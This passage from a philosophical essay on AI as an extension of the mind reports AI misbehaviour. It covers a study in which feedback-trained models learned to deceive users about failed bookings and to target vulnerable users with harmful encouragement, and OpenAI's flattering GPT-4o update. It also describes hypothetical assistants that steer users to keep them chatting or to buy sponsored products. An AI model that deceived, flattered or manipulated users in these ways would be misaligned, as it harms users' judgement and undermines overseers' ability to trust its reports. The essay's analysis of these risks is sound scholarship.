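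Case reports can establish that an AI affirmed a delusion and, when the chat log survives, who introduced each idea and in what order. They can't show how common such cases are, because dramatic cases are more likely to reach courts and newspapers. They also can't show whether the AI worsened the delusion, the person sought out the AI because they were already deluded, or both. Dohnány et al. propose that chatbots' tendencies and users' own biases reinforce each other, which fits the escalating conversations in Sharma and colleagues' data. Testing this would require following the same people over time, starting before their beliefs changed.

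These cases also expose a weakness in fidelity. An AI that corrects its user's reasoning but keeps her premises can help her build a consistent delusion if one of them is false. Osler gives the example of asking Claude how to recover a huge inheritance that her mother is hiding in a Swiss vault. Claude accepts the story and suggests talking to her mother or hiring a lawyer. It has no independent knowledge of her family, so better fact-checking wouldn't help much. It could ask how she knows about the vault, but it would have to rely on her answer, while a friend who knew her mother might realise at once that there was no inheritance.

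## Whether a system with trained objectives can be part of a mind

A chatbot trained for people's approval can develop a tendency to agree with them, and Otto's notebook has nothing comparable. A *trained objective* is what a model's training rewarded, together with the stable aims or tendencies that resulted. If having a trained objective disqualifies a system from being part of a person's mind, the extension goals apply to very few current assistants.

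### The autonomy condition

Hernández-Orallo and Vold call an AI's lack of autonomy "crucial" to seeing it as an extension and not a collaborator. In their view, an extender supplies a service, such as recognising speech or translating a clause, which the person uses for whatever they are doing. Software can be very good at translating without having any task of its own. An AI that takes on a job and carries it out is working beside the person (A + E) or in their place (A ← E). *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) adopts the same condition, describing extenders as non-autonomous parts of a hybrid that is autonomous as a whole.

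The condition makes it easier to say whose work something is. Hernández-Orallo and Vold hold that whatever A[E] creates should belong to A alone, while A and E would share whatever A + E creates. Giving A sole ownership seems fair if A chose what to make and E only helped make it.

However, they also allow that a parent can extend a child, and that one partner in a close couple can extend the other. Parents are clearly autonomous. One way to reconcile this with the condition is to apply the condition to the role rather than the whole person. A mother has her own projects, but she isn't pursuing one when she supplies the word her son is looking for. This would also explain how one AI product can be both an extension and a collaborator.

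Cassinadri and Bianchini (2026), in *Varieties and dynamics of cognitive extensions via AI systems*, reject the condition. They argue that autonomous AI can extend a person's cognition, and that extension doesn't have to improve it. Like Heersmink, they treat integration as having several dimensions. They also distinguish three relations between a person and an AI, which everyday tools can illustrate:

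- **Constitutive.** The task couldn't exist without the tool, as reading couldn't exist without text.
- **Complementary.** The tool helps with something the person could do alone, as a note on the front door helps someone remember their keys.
- **Substitutive.** The tool does most of the work, as a satnav does when the driver only has to tell left from right.

"Constitutive" here describes the tool's relation to the task. Reading requires text, for example, whether or not the page is part of the reader's mind. The same assistant can also complement a person's writing when it comments on a draft and substitute for her writing when it produces the draft. More autonomy makes substitution easier, which is a reason to ask what the person still contributes, but it doesn't prove that she contributes nothing.

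Their point about improvement is easier to accept. Inga's memory is still hers when it misleads her, and if Otto had written down the wrong street for the museum, he would have walked there because he believed the museum was there. Bianchini (2026), in *Where and How AI Shapes our Thinking is the Key Point*, likewise holds that AI can shape thinking in supportive, indifferent or detrimental ways. This matters for alignment because if an extension had to be beneficial, a harmful AI would by definition not be part of the mind, and no extension could be misaligned.

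Telakivi and colleagues imagine Riku, who can't read other people's emotions until he wears a helmet that recognises them from faces and voices. They also imagine Reko, whose scheduling assistant takes over so many daily decisions that he no longer feels in charge. Both devices are coupled to a person, but the helmet intuitively seems to be part of Riku, while the assistant seems to be something outside Reko that gets in his way.

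Telakivi and colleagues suggest that whether a tool is part of someone's thinking is a separate question from whether it is part of the agent responsible for that thinking. Reko's assistant could then be part of how he thinks without all of its choices counting as his. This weakens Wheeler's inference from "the tool is part of the user's mind" to "its judgements are the user's own".

### System 0 and cognitive colonization

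Gutoreva and colleagues took the name System 0, which they use for AI that filters what people see before they deliberate, from the technologist Massimo Chiriatti and his co-workers. For Chiriatti's group, a person's System 0 consists of all the AI systems she deals with, but only to the extent that she can take in their output. For instance, when Google shows an AI-written overview above its search results, it does her searching for her and also determines what she is likely to learn.

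Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, develop this into an account of how AI can bring outside interests into the structure of the self. They call the process *cognitive colonization*, and look for two markers:

- **Uptake before reflection.** The AI's output enters a person's thinking before she has considered it. A driver takes the satnav's route as the way to go, not as a recommendation.
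- **Steering that doesn't answer to her aims.** Outside criteria push the output in some direction, she can't see them, and they don't respond to what she would endorse on reflection. In an example they call speculative, a watch tells its wearer that she is stressed, using an idea of stress that reflects particular populations and commercial incentives.

A satnav that simply finds the fastest route has only the first marker. A search engine that ranks results by hidden payments has the second, but may not have the first if its user is wary.

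Their full definition has four conditions: the user habitually relies on the AI and adopts its judgements as her own, outside criteria govern the AI, those criteria are hidden from her, and the AI's output would fail her own reflective test. The last condition is what makes the arrangement objectionable. An AI can therefore work well as an extension of her mind and still be misaligned. It might find her a good restaurant every time while steadily narrowing what she is willing to try, because familiar choices keep her using it.

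On this account, "cognitive surrender" is the wrong description, because the AI is part of the user's mind and not an outside adviser she could surrender to or refuse. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues conclude that vigilance alone won't solve the problem, since the AI has helped to form the judgement she would use to be vigilant.

They present colonization as a theoretical construct, and the evidence for it is thinner than for influence. They cite the medical experiment in which people kept making a biased AI's errors after they lost access to it, and Glickman and Sharot's finding that people learned a network's bias. But pupils also keep their teachers' mistakes, and Hernández-Orallo and Vold would count both results as learning, not extension. Glickman and Sharot's participants also knew that their partner was separate from them.

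Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues recommend a more direct test, which is to interrupt the AI and see how surprised and disoriented people are. If a woman is astonished to find that she can't plan her week without her assistant, it was probably doing more of her planning than she realised. But this would only show that she depended on it without noticing, which a defender of embedded cognition could accept. The test also wouldn't show whose interests the assistant had served.

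### Midtended cognition

Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2025), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that neither tool use nor ordinary collaboration describes these cases well. They imagine someone at a conference who calls the philosopher Gilles Deleuze inspiring and starts to criticize his writing, but can't find the right word. A colleague offers "abstruse", and the speaker uses it and carries on. The speaker held that opinion but couldn't finish the sentence without help. An AI could soon supply such words just as readily.

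They contrast this with a potter at work. On one view of extended thinking, a pot's form emerges from the interaction between the potter's hands and the clay, so the clay does more than receive a plan from the potter's head. But only the potter has a purpose. Generative AI is like clay that starts to shape itself by anticipating the potter's movements, which gives the process a second source of form.

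Their term *midtended cognition* falls between "intended" and "extended". It describes cases where a generative system contributes to something a person is intentionally making, and the person keeps some sense of authorship. They consider this closer to social thinking than to tool use, and compare it to jazz musicians improvising together. They don't consider it fully social, because they don't regard current AI as an autonomous agent. Its output is *purpose-structured*, meaning that it has the shape of purposeful work because the system learned from purposeful people, though the system has no purposes of its own. Bandmates can argue about where the music should go and change each other's minds, whereas an AI can produce the words of such an argument without having a stake in it.

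Two dimensions help classify cases. *Depth* is how fine-grained the exchange is, from finished products, through sentences and words, to bodily movements and neural activity. *Width* is how much context the system draws on, from the last word typed to everything the user has written or read. Asking a chatbot for a complete email is shallow, and Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo class it as conversation. The autocomplete assistant in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment comes closer to midtention.

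A tool that fits one person closely is more tightly integrated with her, which normally sounds like a virtue. But Otto fitted his notebook to himself, whereas a company usually fits an AI to its user. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo describe a diner who can't decide on a white wine. Her AI glasses whisper the name of one whose producer has paid for promotion. It suits the fish, the weather and her tastes, and she might have chosen it herself, but she might equally have chosen either of two others on the list.

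This is a hard case for fidelity. The glasses seem to pass because their suggestion follows from her own reasons, but those reasons support all three wines equally, and the payment determines which one they suggest. In many real choices, a user's reasons support several options equally, so an outside interest can decide between them for years without contradicting the user. An AI could offer all three names or choose one at random, but if it did neither, checking each suggestion against her reasons wouldn't reveal that.

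The definition is weak where it relies on a sense of authorship, because the diner would sincerely say that she chose the wine. Zindulka and colleagues found that people misremember which ideas came from an AI. People may also adopt a suggestion out of laziness, or because they assume that the AI's standards are higher than their own. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo accept that feeling like the author of a work doesn't make it wholly one's own.

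### Habits, cravings and the parity reply

A defender of AI extensions can answer that brains have trained objectives too. Parts of the brain learn from reward, and what they learn often conflicts with what the person wants. A man who has given up smoking still craves a cigarette after dinner. A woman setting out to visit a friend takes the road to work out of habit. Nobody concludes that the craving or the habit belongs to someone else's mind. If it doesn't matter whether something is inside the head, as the parity principle holds, then an AI's trained objectives shouldn't disqualify it from being part of a mind either.

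The craving even shows much of what Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues look for, since it arrives before reflection and pushes the smoker towards something he wouldn't endorse. They raise a similar problem, that implicit biases in a person's fast, intuitive thinking also fail the test of reflective endorsement. They answer that intuition is *native*, because it grew with the person's brain, body and history, while an AI is only *integrated*. They compare the AI to a naturalised citizen, who is fully a citizen but became one by another route. Even a child who grew up with an AI would have integrated it without making it native.

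This answer is unconvincing. Under the parity principle, location isn't supposed to determine whether something is part of a mind, and calling a part "native" makes location matter again. The comparison with citizenship doesn't help either, because a naturalised citizen comes from elsewhere but isn't a colonist. Where a part came from doesn't show whose interests it serves. A native craving can kill the person who has it, while a foreign memory implant that did exactly what its owner wanted would be harmless. If AI differs from a craving in a way that matters, the difference must be something other than origin.

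One possible difference between a smoker's craving and an AI's trained objectives is who shapes the reward signal. Evolution and the smoker's own past shaped his craving without any commercial aim. But tobacco companies also designed a product to exploit the way he learns, and the craving is still his. So something can be part of a person's mind even if outsiders shaped it. The two cases do differ in continuing control. A developer can replace the model behind an assistant overnight, whereas a tobacco company can't directly change what the smoker finds rewarding overnight. Someone who has trusted the old model for years may keep trusting the new one.

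The parts of a brain also *share a fate* with the person, so a smoker's craving ends when the smoker dies. Brain systems that learn from reward evolved in bodies that survived or failed as wholes, which limited how far those systems could work against the body. The limit is loose, as smoking shows. A model is tied even less closely to its user. If the user's judgement declines, nothing happens to the model, and its developer loses a customer only if the user notices and leaves.

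Yet Otto's notebook doesn't share his fate, since he would survive a fire that destroyed it. So sharing a fate can't be necessary for being part of a mind. It matters instead for trust, because a part with tendencies of its own, unlike a notebook, needs something to keep them in line with the whole.

The remaining question is whether the person can retrain the part. The smoker can avoid the café where he used to smoke and chew gum after dinner until the craving fades, though this is slow and often fails. An assistant is easier to change in one respect, because a one-sentence instruction can alter how it writes. But that instruction works within limits the developer set, and it doesn't change what the model learned in training. Someone with the skill and equipment could retrain a model with downloadable weights on her own computer. Others can edit the assistant's memory, give it standing instructions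 or switch to another product.

Retraining is the most useful of these tests because people can carry it out. A user who thinks her assistant is too quick to agree can ask it to stop, wait a month and then show it a bad plan. If it praises the plan, her correction changed only its manner, and it still tends to agree too quickly.

The parity reply therefore succeeds against the claim that a system with trained objectives can't be part of a mind, but it doesn't show that such a system is a good part to have. Cravings, for example, are also parts of people, and people try hard to get rid of them.

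### Three senses of having an objective

Whether trained objectives conflict with the extension goals depends on what "having an objective" means. Suppose a developer trains a companion chatbot by rewarding long conversations, so that conversation length is its *training score*. An ordinary language model's parameters stay fixed after training, so the score needn't play any part when the user is talking to it.

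The trained chatbot ends nearly every reply with a question, which is a *stable tendency*. The user finds the questions tiresome and asks it to stop. If it stops and the conversations become shorter, it probably had only a tendency. But suppose it starts bringing up her worries just as she is about to leave, and when she objects to that, it breaks off its stories halfway through. Its behaviour now changes in ways that keep the conversations long, which is evidence of a *goal pursued across situations*.

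An AI can have any of these without the others. Training for approval can produce flattery that nobody meant to reward, and a user can give an AI a temporary goal that no training score measured.

| Sense of "objective" | Extension goals most at risk | How the conflict arises |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | Non-manipulation, on definitions that turn on incentives | If people's ratings are the score, training favours whatever wins them over |
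| Stable tendency | Fidelity and retained ability | Answers lean the same way whatever the user's reasons are; complete answers every time leave her little practice |
| Goal pursued across situations | Non-manipulation, on definitions that require intent, and retained ability | The user's objections or her independence can stand in the way of the result |

None of these prevents transparency-in-use, which only makes them harder for the user to notice.

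Tendencies are the easiest for a user to handle once she knows about them. The woman deciding whether to leave her job can discount the advice of an assistant that always leans towards leaving. She can't do this reliably with a system that pursues her resignation as a goal, because if she discounts its encouragement, it may switch to telling her alarming facts about her employer.

A system can pursue a goal across situations and remain faithful to its user if the goal is the user's own. A satnav, for example, finds a new route after every missed turn, and drivers want it to. Conflict begins when the system pursues a result the user wouldn't choose.

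### Whether language models have goals of their own

A philosopher might object that a language model can't have goals in the third sense at all. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, provide the most developed argument of this kind. They hold that an autonomous agent must meet three conditions:

- **Individuality.** It produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
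- **Normativity.** Because it could fail to sustain itself, some things are good for it and others bad.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** It is the source of what it does, and adjusts its dealings with its surroundings according to those norms.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, it would fall apart without nutrients, and it moves itself towards them. Human habits can meet the conditions at another level, because they form a network that people maintain by acting on it. For example, a philosopher struggles over a sentence because getting it right matters to the person she has become. Habits are also ours because they help to make up the self whose aims they sometimes frustrate.

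Barandiaran and Almendros argue that a language model clearly fails the first two conditions. People and machines keep it running, and its training reduces an error measure that engineers chose and that has no effect on whether the model survives. It partly fails the third because it needs a prompt to start. They compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to leave himself notes about his goals.

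*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also finds no strong evidence that these systems have the intentionality or forms of agency that people sometimes attribute to them. It considers the theory that a model's words refer to things in the world because its internal states map onto those things. Even if that theory is right, it doesn't follow that the model performs the mapping intentionally.

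Whether a language model counts as an agent depends largely on the standard used. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that philosophers who define the mind by how it processes information can comfortably call language models agents. The two draw their own conditions for agency from theories that tie the mind to life and the body, so someone who rejects those theories has little reason to accept their conclusion.

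Agent software gives a language model much of what the *Memento* hero's notes gave him. It can store a goal, break it into steps, use tools, check the results and pass work to other models. Barandiaran and Almendros accepted that such additions bring a system closer to the third condition, but they doubted that agents would work well without a person to catch their mistakes. They imagined an agent that follows a cake recipe with 98% accuracy and still puts eggshells in the mixture and the mixture in the fridge. That doubt is now out of date, because agents in 2026 carry out long tasks, notice when a step has failed and try another way, which is what pursuing a goal across situations means in practice.

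Better performance doesn't affect the first two conditions, since an agent that works all day still has nothing to lose if it fails. The argument therefore supports the claim that an agent's goals aren't its *own* in the way that a bacterium's are, but not the claim that it pursues no goals. For the extension goals, whether the agent pursues goals matters more than whether those goals are its own. A user needs protection from a system that keeps finding ways around her objections, whether or not it has anything to lose.

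The argument's conclusion that AI agents aren't autonomous doesn't make them extensions under the strict view, because "autonomy" has two meanings here. Barandiaran and Almendros use it to mean setting one's own norms, while Hernández-Orallo and Vold use it to mean performing a task without a person, and give self-driving cars and delivery robots as examples. An agent that books a holiday unaided has a great deal of autonomy in the second sense, even if it has none in the first.

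Such an agent may be outside its user's mind only because the two aren't coupled. While it compares flights for an hour, she is doing something else, and her thinking and its processing don't affect each other. If the same model finishes her sentences that evening, the two are tightly coupled again. Its training hasn't changed, so the tendencies that steered its choice of flights can now steer what she writes.

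## Who sets the objectives of today's AI assistants

An assistant's developer trains most of its tendencies into it in stages, and each stage can pull the assistant away from its user's reasoning. Suppose a woman asks for help with a resignation letter, and she is leaving because the new office is too far from the river where she rows.

The developer first trains a model to predict what comes next in an enormous amount of text. This teaches the model to write, but also biases it towards what people usually write. The draft may mention new challenges and leave out the river, much as a speech decoder is more likely to output "flute" than "lute".

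Next, the developer has the model write answers, has people or other AI models score them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If warm answers score higher, she may get a warm letter when she wanted a cold one.

The developer also writes rules for how the model should behave and rewards answers that fit them. These rules reflect the developer's judgement about users in general. In the October 2025 edition of its published rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the assistant to interpret ambiguous requests by generally assuming that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being". That is a sensible guess about a stranger, but it works against anyone whose reasons for asking are unusual. Finally, a company that builds a product on the model can add its own instructions, which the user may never see.

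### Training on users' approval

Scores can also come from users, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in a chat window. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns from such ratings. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, talked to users simulated by other language models, which rated its replies. The researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version. They set up four kinds of conversation in which harmful behaviour could earn approval.

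| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem, such as a temptation to use drugs | Support for what the user wanted to do | Encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails out of the user's sight | Not hearing about the error | Claim that the booking had worked, or talk the user out of the trip |
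| Advice on whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Omit the drawbacks so that the user would try it |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the user's view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In these first tests every user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for the personal problems because many people would rather hear a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated that test with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

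Training can reward a model for targeting even a small group of vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users approve only of encouragement and 98% approve only of sound advice. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns approval 98% of the time, but training favours a model that gives each group what it approves of, because that model earns approval every time. The targeting is also easy to miss. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable group.

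Standard tests also missed the problem. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on tests of flattery and toxic language, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared. Mixing in safety training improved the test scores but did little to reduce the problem, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Having a second AI remove harmful conversations before training often reduced the problem, but in the booking conversations the model stopped lying about its failures and steered users away from booking instead.

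The researchers also let one of the models write private reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the model almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. Like other written reasoning, this may not describe how the model reached its reply.

The experiment shows what a model can learn when some users reward harmful behaviour, but not how many real users would reward it. All the users were simulated, and the researchers decided how they would react. The researchers describe the set-up for advice on harmful actions as unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, and attempts to train over up to ten steps were too unstable to increase the harm. The models were small even for 2024, although the effect also appeared in a larger one with 27 billion parameters.

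The most worrying result for a cognitive extension is that a model can target its tactics at individual users. A model usually has no information about individual paid raters, so it can learn only what works on raters in general. An assistant with a memory has information about its particular user. Heersmink measures integration partly by how closely a tool fits one person, and the information that makes a close fit possible also lets the model predict which tactics will work on that person.

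### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a related failure with real users, caused by an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update, released over 24 and 25 April, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's hidden instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

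The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery. The assistant's memory of its user made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that memory did so generally.

Adding a reward can do this without anyone intending it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores a candid answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.5, while users rate them 0.4 and 0.9.

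| Weight on users' ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Training rewards candour until users' ratings count for more than 37.5% of the total. It then rewards flattery, even though the main signal still scores the candid answer higher.

OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on release measured flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' reaction over the testers' and later called this "the wrong call". In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics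 look good.

This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes. But it fits what Williams and colleagues found in simulation. The main difference is that GPT-4o flattered people in general, so its testers could notice. They might well have missed flattery aimed at 2% of users.

Developers who ignore what users like and rely on their own judgement can also make mistakes. In *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism*, Bye and Kuhlmann (2026) discuss OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o altogether in 2026, which affected an estimated 800,000 people, many of whom protested. They argue that others treated the protests as symptoms of unhealthy dependence, when they were also testimony about what people had lost. Bye and Kuhlmann accept that companies can engineer attachment for profit, but they object to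 presuming that users misunderstand their own experience. Under that presumption, protective rules can override ways of thinking that work for someone, and they expect neurodivergent people to bear much of the harm.

The flattery could still have caused a user's attachment, as it could have for the man who asked for permanent praise. Nobody can tell from a thumbs-up or a developer's general suspicion whether it did.

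### What the developers' rules require

Developers publish rules for their AI assistants partly to show people their aims. Most of these rules concern an assistant that works for someone rather than one that is part of someone's mind. OpenAI's 2025 Spec calls the assistant a tool but also compares it to a conscientious employee who reports "to the user or developer", and an employee can report to more than one person.

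OpenAI ranked the instructions given to its AI assistants. Its own fixed rules came first, followed by its other instructions, those of the developer who built the product, and those of the user. Default guidelines came last, and a user could override them without saying so explicitly. One of OpenAI's examples is a maths tutor whose developer has told it to give hints and not solutions. When a student tells it to ignore this and solve the problem, it keeps giving hints. In another example, a shop's AI assistant is told not to mention other stores and to steer customers who ask about them back to the shop's products. The same ranking protects both the shop's sales and the student's ability to think without the AI.

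OpenAI let developers restrict users partly because it trusted that developers who did so too much would lose business. Competition gives less protection to someone who thinks with the assistant, because she can't reject a restriction she doesn't know about.

The 2025 Spec addressed two of the dangers directly. OpenAI committed not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or to undermine human autonomy. A rule called "No other objectives" barred the assistant from pursuing anything beyond what its instructions entail, including its own survival. That rule covers goals that a model pursues across situations, but a model can follow it perfectly and still tend to agree too quickly.

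OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five underlying values. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and the other four are human agency, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". Users still direct the model's work only within limits set by OpenAI and the developer. A new subsection explains how memories and earlier conversations should inform the model's view of what someone wants.

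The list bears on the relabelling argument because OpenAI would have had less reason to list agency separately if serving intent already guaranteed that people could think for themselves. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI was only spelling out what people want.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), he complains that any one of several rules would settle many of the new examples, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that current models don't yet fully follow the new version. Behaviour can differ greatly from the rules, as it did when OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o even though its Spec already discouraged flattery.

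*Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, contrasts the Spec's rules, each with a specific authority, with Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, which is meant to describe what "constitutes" Claude. Anthropic still gives itself the most trust, followed by *operators*, the businesses that build on Claude, and then users. For instance, an operator can stop users from changing the language Claude answers in, but can't turn Claude against users' basic interests.

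Anthropic rules out manipulating people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reasoning. It considers it a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. It accepts that people will rely on Claude for things they can't do themselves, and asks whether they would endorse that reliance on reflection. These positions come close to the extension goals, including the narrower version of retained ability, which covers only the abilities a person has reason to keep.

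The constitution also asks Claude to care about users' well-being. *Claude's Constitution, and AI News for Philosophers*, a newsletter post, objects that it leaves "wellbeing" undefined, so Claude might use whichever meaning justifies what it is doing. Williams and colleagues' models similarly defended harmful advice as good for the user. A definition might not have stopped them, since they also misread the facts to justify the advice.

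Microsoft has published Microsoft AI's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for consultation. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, described it to Reuters as a constitution of sorts for future models (*Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). The 37-page draft aims to keep people in meaningful control of superintelligent AI and will guide models from 2027 (Revell, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, 2026). According to THE Journal, an education technology magazine, the draft puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, and requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

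This kind of control matters most for agents that act in the world. An assistant that finishes its user's sentences could obey every order to stop and still shift her opinions, because she would have to notice its influence before telling it to stop.

### Refusing to help a user harm others

All these developers also want their models to refuse some requests. Suppose a man asks his assistant for a letter that will convince his elderly aunt she will die alone unless she changes her will in his favour.

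An assistant could write this letter and still meet every extension goal, because the letter follows from the user's premises and aims, his attention stays on his aunt, nobody manipulates *him*, and he could write the next letter without help. The ban on manipulation protects the user but not the people he writes to. Intent alignment, read literally, doesn't protect the aunt either, because the letter is what he wants. Both standards need a separate limit on harm to other people.

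If the assistant refuses, it answers to someone besides its user, so one could argue that it is not part of his mind. His memory would supply his aunt's fears whatever he wanted them for, and Otto's notebook would hold a cruel plan as readily as an address. OpenAI describes harmful instructions as a direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm, and a part of the user's mind is supposed to favor empowering him.

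On the other hand, people's own minds often stop them from doing what they set out to do. The nephew might sit down to write the letter himself and find that he can't go through with it. His scruples probably came from parents, teachers and laws, but they are still his. On this view, the assistant's refusal resembles conscience.

How closely the refusal resembles conscience depends on why the assistant refuses. People can examine their own scruples and revise them when they hear a better argument. Under OpenAI's 2025 Spec, the assistant should generally decline to debate how its higher-ranking rules apply, which makes it harder to trick but also makes its refusal less like a scruple. The Spec also barred it from acting as an enforcer of morality. OpenAI has explained that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously, so its model refuses because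 a rule outranks the user. Anthropic hopes that Claude will hold good values of its own, so Claude's refusal would be closer to conscience, but the conscience would be Claude's, not the nephew's.

The refusal can still be his if he would be ashamed to see someone else send such a letter. An assistant that reminds him of this is drawing on his own standards, as it did when it corrected the patient's 90%. If he has no such standards, the refusal comes from outside, and for this task the assistant behaves like a colleague who won't take part (A + E). It can still be part of his thinking when he plans a holiday, but being part of someone's mind isn't always the most important thing for an AI to be.

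Refusals can also hide other interests. Limiting the nephew protects the aunt, but no third party needs protection from a customer who wants to hear about a rival shop. In both cases the assistant should refuse openly. If it instead wrote the nephew a deliberately weak letter, or left the best product off the customer's list, it would be shaping their thinking without their knowledge.

### Advertising, rent and loyalty

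Payment gives developers another reason to shape what an assistant does. Will Stronge, head of the Autonomy Institute, a research organisation, asks what it means to pay monthly rent for part of one's mind and to find adverts in it. In *The ethics of extension* (2026), he criticises Chalmers for comparing Google to books and heating, because Google keeps profiting from each use. Stronge wants public funding, open standards and cooperative ownership for tools that serve core mental functions. He also wants democratic oversight of their design and limits on designs that capture attention. He suggests that a public AI agency, similar to a health service, could provide access to the tools and regulate them.

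A company that rents out an assistant can change it while the customer is using it, and can profit from how she uses it. These are stronger objections than the rent itself, since someone who pays every month for contact lenses hasn't lost control of her eyes. Public ownership would remove the shareholders, but governments also have interests in what people think, so Stronge wants protection from both political and commercial interference.

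He also discusses the philosopher Seth Lazar's idea of AI that people run on their own machines and fully control. This would prevent a company from suddenly replacing the model or adding hidden instructions. But a model that learned to flatter in training would still flatter when run on its owner's machine.

OpenAI says it intends to optimise answers "for user benefit and not revenue", and that it will never use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity. In one example from the 2025 Spec, a user with little money asks about a paid plan. The assistant should compare the plans and say that the free one may be enough.

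The rule behind that example bars the assistant from seeking revenue for OpenAI or other providers of language models, but not for the shops and app makers that build on those models. So if a company other than the model's provider made the diner's AI glasses, their suggestion of a sponsored wine could comply, though another rule might require them to disclose the payment. Even disclosure might not help her much if she has stopped noticing the glasses.

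Legal scholars have proposed a stronger remedy. Jack Balkin argues that online companies should be *information fiduciaries*, with duties to their users like those doctors and lawyers owe. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog propose a *duty of loyalty*, which would forbid companies to design products that work against the best interests of the people who trust them.

Loyalty works better than fidelity in the diner's case, since her own reasons fit all three wines equally. An adviser with a fiduciary duty who takes a secret commission generally has to hand it over even if the client got a good deal, because the conflict of interest is itself the wrong. The duty also falls on the company, so a court needn't decide whether the AI was trying to do anything. And it allows refusal, since even a loyal lawyer may not help a client commit fraud.

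Lina Khan and David Pozen object that a company's directors already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users, especially if the company's income comes from advertisers. A company funded by subscriptions doesn't depend on advertisers, but it still gains when its customers can't manage without it.

A duty of loyalty would also fit the GPT-4o update poorly if nobody at OpenAI meant to profit from flattering people. A duty of care would fit better, because it requires a company to take reasonable precautions. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but wasn't testing for it before release.

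## Deep brain stimulation and devices that change what their users want

Doctors already work under a duty of care, and some implant devices that can alter a patient's mood and judgement. In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon places electrodes in the brain and runs wires under the skin to a battery-powered pulse generator, usually in the chest. Doctors use it mostly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, where it can relieve slowness, stiffness and shaking. Unlike speech and movement implants, which carry signals out of the brain, a stimulator sends signals in, and its user can't examine them before they take effect.

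### How adaptive stimulation works

A conventional stimulator delivers the same current whether the patient is moving well or badly. An adaptive one changes the current as it goes:

1. The electrodes also record activity near the place they stimulate. The usual signal is the strength of beta waves, a brain rhythm that tends to be stronger when a patient's medication is wearing off.
2. The device compares this strength with one or two thresholds.
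3. With one threshold, it raises the current when the signal is above the threshold and lowers it when the signal is below. With two, it raises the current above the upper threshold, lowers it below the lower one, and otherwise leaves it alone.

Suppose a patient's signal runs from 0 to 100 and her thresholds are 40 and 60. A reading of 75 makes the device raise the current. If her doctor moves the upper threshold to 80, the same reading leaves the current unchanged. She may then spend the next hour moving more slowly, but with less risk of the involuntary movements that too much stimulation can cause. A pianist and a retired teacher might reasonably want different settings.

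The clinical team chooses the signal and the thresholds. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* (2025), which followed eight patients, lists both choices among the difficulties of programming the device, along with interference that made it adjust wrongly. The thresholds amount to an objective that the user doesn't set. She can ask the team to change it, but between appointments the device responds only to her beta waves.

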